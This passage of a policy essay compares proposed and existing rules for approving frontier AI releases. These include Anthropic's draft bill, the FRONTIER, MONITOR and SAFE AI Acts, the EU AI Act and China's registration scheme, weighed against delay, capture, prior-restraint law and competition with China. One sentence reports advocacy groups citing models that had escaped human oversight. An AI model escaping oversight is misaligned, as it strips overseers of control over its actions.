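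The draft's main protection against favouritism is that officials would have to prove their case to a judge, who is outside the administration. But Commerce would still choose which companies to take to court. A judge hearing a case against Anthropic would consider whether its model was dangerous, not why officials had left OpenAI alone. The evaluators' reports could help, because they would show whether Commerce had ignored a similar warning about another company.

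Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Both use the same casualty and damage figures, but Anthropic's list of dangers is shorter, leaving out chemical and nuclear weapons, for example. Getting the required approval from a judge also takes time that officials may not have if a model is already helping attackers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

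Congress could keep the protection of judicial review with less delay by letting Commerce stop a model's release for a few days on its own authority. The order would expire unless a judge extended it, so an official with a weak case would gain little from using the power.

### Registration in China

China already requires companies to register AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people before opening them to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, companies register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company must first assess the service's safety, which under the official technical standard includes testing it on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Much of the test concerns political content, such as whether the answers undermine state power or "core socialist values". The regulator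 can ask for changes and publishes a list of registered services. For the related registration of algorithms, it has 30 working days to act on a complete application and must give reasons if it rejects an incomplete one. The Measures set no deadline for the wider review and no appeal process of their own, so a rejected company has to rely on general administrative law. They do not apply to services offered only outside mainland China.

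### The powers compared

| Law or proposal | Who decides | Test | When | Reasons and appeal | Power over customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | After launch | Written grounds, usually a hearing first; EU courts | Can restrict or withdraw a model; no stated power to pick customers |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, as defined in July | By emergency order | Ordinary US agency law | Can suspend or restrict a model |
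| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Approval after independent testing | Before release | Ordinary US agency law | Permits or blocks a release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards; serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Before release or internal use | "Due process" promised; ordinary US agency law | Blocks a release |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion | When evaluators or officials find the risk | Court decides first | Blocks release or use |
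| Chinese registration | Cyberspace Administration | Safety assessment, largely of content | Before public launch | General administrative law | Registers or refuses a service |

None of these schemes is designed for officials to approve a developer's customers one at a time, as they did for GPT-5.6. The closest provision is a power to "restrict" a model. If Congress wants to prevent officials from using such a power to choose customers, it should say so, or at least require officials to publish general criteria and apply them to every applicant.

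### The case for approval, and the objections

The best argument for a statute is that voluntary schemes depend on developers' goodwill. A company can leave an accord, while a licence requirement applies to careless developers as well as careful ones. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They pointed to models that had escaped human oversight, and wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models could do.

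These are good arguments for binding safety rules, but they do not show that officials must approve every release. The EU has binding rules but lets developers release models without waiting for approval. Prior approval is more valuable when a model could do irreversible damage within days of release, as with one that helps people make a biological weapon or one whose weights anyone can download.

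#### Delay

A regulator can only approve models as fast as it can test them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a requirement to pass a test before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If CAISI had staff to test only one model at a time and three arrived together, it would have to delay two of them or let them be released untested. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Underfunding could cause all three US proposals to fail, but the MONITOR Act would make developers wait in the meantime.

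Congress addressed a similar problem in medicine in 1992, when it let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The agency agreed to target dates for its decisions, and reviews became much faster. An AI regulator could do the same, though a month's delay would matter more for AI models than for drugs because models go out of date sooner. A delay would also keep hospitals and utilities waiting for better tools to defend themselves.

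#### Capture by large companies

A regulator that relies on a few companies for fees, staff and technical advice may come to share their views. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly argued for licensing powerful models. OpenAI may have been sincere, but licensing also favours established companies, which can afford compliance departments that start-ups cannot. Neely similarly argues, about Anthropic's draft, that companies writing their own rules tend to set the bar "where the proposer can clear it".

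The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by exempting small companies from its heaviest duties, but a start-up with a dangerous model and little revenue may then face only light rules. The Act's private assessors would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if they missed serious problems. Large companies also have complaints. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, warned that the audits in the earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

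The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to design a licence carefully, but a weak argument for keeping the current system. A few large companies already know the secret framework, while smaller ones cannot read it. Under a statute, the smaller companies could at least comment on the rules and challenge them in court.

#### Prior restraint of speech

Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and American courts treat such bans with great suspicion. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech, but if it is, the MONITOR Act would be the easiest of the three to challenge in court.

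In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a censor's approval before a cinema could show a film. It held that a censor must act within a short, fixed time, go to court quickly, and carry the burden of proof there. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down a licensing rule for newspaper racks because the mayor could refuse a licence for almost any reason. In 1999, a federal appeals panel used similar reasoning to rule for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export licence to post encryption code. The panel objected to the officials' wide discretion and the lack of firm deadlines and court review. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

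The government would rely on *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court imposed fewer procedural requirements on a city's permit scheme for park events because the city did not judge what people said there. Either way, Congress would be safer with clear criteria, a short deadline and quick court review. Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* standard because officials would have to persuade a judge before they could block anything.

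#### Losing ground to China

A US licence would delay American models while Chinese companies kept releasing theirs. Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, its rival to Fable, 38 days after Fable first went on sale, so a 30-day review would have used up most of Fable's lead in the market.

China's own registration rules weaken this argument less than they might seem to. Chinese companies also need their government's consent to serve the public at home, but they can offer models abroad without registering them, and those models compete with American ones for foreign customers. The EU's rules are more even-handed because they apply to any developer that sells in Europe, including Chinese ones.

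The objection is weaker for the research race. A developer waiting for permission to sell a model can usually still use it to build the next one, so a short delay hurts revenue and customer numbers more than technical progress. The SAFE AI Act would be different because it covers internal use and would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Its supporters want to slow that growth when it becomes dangerous, and the limits would apply to American companies even if China accepted none.
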